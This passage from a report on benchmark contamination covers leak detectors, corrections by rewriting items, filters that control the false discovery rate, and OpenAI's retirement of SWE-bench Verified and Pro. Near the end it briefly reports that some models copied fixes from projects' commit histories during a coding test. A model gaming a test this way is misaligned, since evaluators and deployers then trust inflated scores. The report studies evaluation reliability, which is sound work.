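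Detectors are of limited help in confirming that the leaked share is small. According to the formula Shihab and colleagues use to plan audits, a detector with an efficacy of 0.3 has an 80% chance of detecting a leak in a 500-item benchmark only if at least 37% of the items leaked. Such a detector could therefore find "no evidence" of a leak even when the leaked share is well above the 10% break-even point. Shihab and colleagues argue that an audit should always report which leaked shares it had the power to detect.

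An evaluator could also justify rewriting everything by proving that $p$ is above the threshold. Shihab and colleagues derive a lower bound on the leaked share that holds for any detector with scores between 0 and 1. It requires separate samples of suspect, clean and leaked items. With 500 items in each sample and 95% confidence, the bound rises above zero only if the suspect items score at least 0.14 higher on average than the clean ones. They found that the bound held but was too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Publication and training dates are usually better evidence than either calculation, unless the questions come from older public material.

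### Which error is the cautious one?

Zhu and colleagues call their detector that flags everything "extremely strict". Such a strict correction is conservative if the score is used to claim that a model is good at something. For example, a hospital choosing a model for medical questions would rather underestimate its accuracy than overestimate it.

Treating every item as leaked can mislead when a low score is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hacking skills. If a model has a clean accuracy of 53% and no items leaked, but rewriting the items makes the test 5 points harder, the model scores 48% and the developer releases it without safeguards. The original score of 53% would have led to the right decision. Leaks normally raise scores, so apart from sampling error the original score is an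 upper limit on clean accuracy, which is what an evaluator needs to rule out an ability. The treat-all score can be above or below clean accuracy, so it doesn't provide a matching lower limit.

A memorised answer may itself be dangerous. For example, a model that has memorised how to make a toxin can still tell a user, so a correction that removes credit for recalled answers also removes evidence of that risk. On tests of reasoning or planning, by contrast, a recalled answer is weak evidence of what the model could do with a new problem.

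An evaluator can weight each kind of error in the rule by how serious it is. The table shows the break-even leaked share for the MMLU example when one kind of error counts three times as much as the other.

| | Form effect of 1.7 points | Form effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates count three times as much | 6% | 17% |
| Both errors count equally | 10% | 24% |
| Underestimates count three times as much | 13% | 31% |

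As the weight on underestimates grows, the thresholds approach 18% and 39%, the points at which rewriting everything no longer overcorrects.

Benchmark scores feed into such decisions. OpenAI says it tracks progress in software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to deploy. The company's audits found many tests that reject correct solutions, so in those cases even the original score was too low to be used as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

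### Publishing all three scores

An evaluator who doesn't know how readers will use a result can publish the original, detector-gated and treat-all scores together. For Phi-3-mini on the MMLU sample, these would be 73.3%, 68.4% and 61.8%. A reader worried about a dangerous ability could use the original score, and one worried about exaggerated claims could use the treat-all score.

Readers may mistake the three scores for a range that contains the true score. For the contaminated Llama-2, all three were above its score on unseen MMLU items. If a model were clean and the rewrites were harder than the original items, the original score would be right and the other two too low. Control items can correct for $d$, but none of the three scores measures the inflation that remains after rewriting.

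Angulo and colleagues propose publishing such information with each score, using a form with four fields: the results for different groups of items, the effort spent getting the model to perform well, the controls against contamination, and whether anyone has regenerated the questions. Evaluators can enter "unknown" in a field. Angulo and colleagues also recommend that evaluators choose the changes to the questions before scoring and report results with intervals for both the original and changed questions.

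Few publishers disclose this much. Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents, from model developers' releases to evaluation papers. Of these, 13% reported the effort spent on eliciting performance, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, so the percentage is rough.

### Filters that control the share of leaked items

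Another alternative is to drop suspect items under a rule that limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of leaked items among those the filter keeps. Opoku and Banahene describe one such method, *Controllable Contamination Detection* (Zhang, Liu and others, 2026), which combines several detectors with adaptive weights and lets the user set the tolerated rate in advance.

Filtering out leaked items is harder when one benchmark must be clean for several models. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) study this problem in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*. One method is to list the items judged clean for each model and keep every item that is on at least one list. This fails because an item can be clean for one model and leaked to another. Keeping only the items on every list can also fail, because the lists may contain the same leaked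 items. If two lists of 100 items share only 30, and those 30 include 10 leaked items, a third of the items kept are leaked. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10% leaked items, 76% of the items kept by the first method were leaked, compared with 37% for the second.

Liu and colleagues start from calibration items that every model is known to have trained on. For each candidate item and each model, they calculate roughly what share of the calibration items look at least as unfamiliar to the model as the candidate does. A low value suggests that the candidate is clean. They take each candidate's highest value across the models, so an item passes only if it looks unfamiliar to all of them, and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With $n$ candidates and a target rate $\alpha$, this procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest value is at most $\alpha k/n$,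 and keeps the $k$ items with the lowest values.

Taking the highest value makes the filter very strict. If four models have all seen an item and their values are independent, the chance that all four fall below 5% is 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single model. The filter therefore throws away most of the clean items too. The paper's method, JECS, estimates how the highest value is actually distributed among leaked items and rescales the value to match. In the simulation, 3.8% of the items it selected were leaked. In a test with Pythia-6.9B, it raised the share of clean items kept from 9.4% to 44.7%.

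A guarantee of this kind limits the inflation in the score however much of the benchmark has leaked. If at most 10% of the kept items are leaked and each carries 33.9 points of inflation, the filtered score is at most about 3.4 points too high on average. In the MMLU example, the treat-all error exceeds that once more than 54% of the benchmark has leaked, so the filter looks attractive above that level. However, filtering leaves a smaller test. If half of a benchmark the size of GSM8K were clean and the filter kept 44.7% of that half, about 300 clean items would remain. A score of 50% on 300 items has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

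The guarantee also depends on the calibration items resembling the leaked candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using the training splits of public benchmarks, matched for topic and length, but differences between training and test splits produced misleading results in one of the methods that Zarzecki and colleagues audited. Items that look unfamiliar to every model may also be harder than average, which would make the filtered score too low, and the guarantee does not cover this error.

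### Replacing the benchmark

Neither a filter nor rewriting would have been enough for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task from a short snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task given only its ID. These detections are convincing, but the method's miss rate is unknown, so the results cannot show that the other tasks are clean.

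The tests were a separate problem. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Knowledge of the original project can make up for such gaps. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled that a required but unmentioned parameter was introduced in version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. Rewording the description would leave the faulty tests in place. The break-even rule targets clean accuracy, but on these tasks a model with no leaked knowledge would fail however well it could program.

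When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, its probes had found fewer leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Over the next eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited those tasks as well. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Since roughly 30% of the tasks were judged broken, the best models must have passed some of them, which is possible because some of the tests accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

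Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. This replacement benchmark had reduced the problem of memorised fixes, but models could still look the fixes up during the test.

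OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new coding benchmarks from scratch. In fields where a program can check an answer, a benchmark can instead generate new versions of its own questions. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) turns 121 competition problems into templates, each with adjustable numbers and a program that checks the answer. One template asks for an $n \times n$ matrix that satisfies certain conditions, with $n$ chosen from 6 to 15. Under the stricter of the benchmark's two measures, a model must solve several versions of a problem to get full credit, so memorising the answer for $n = 10$ helps little. ITD keeps a problem's numbers, so a memorised answer is still correct.

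The templates took a lot of work. The team read about 3,500 problems, selected 158 and discarded 37 of those. Balunović and colleagues later removed five more problems and corrected the checking programs for another five. A model can still learn the general method for a published template when the numbers are new, and finding the method is most of what these problems are meant to test.
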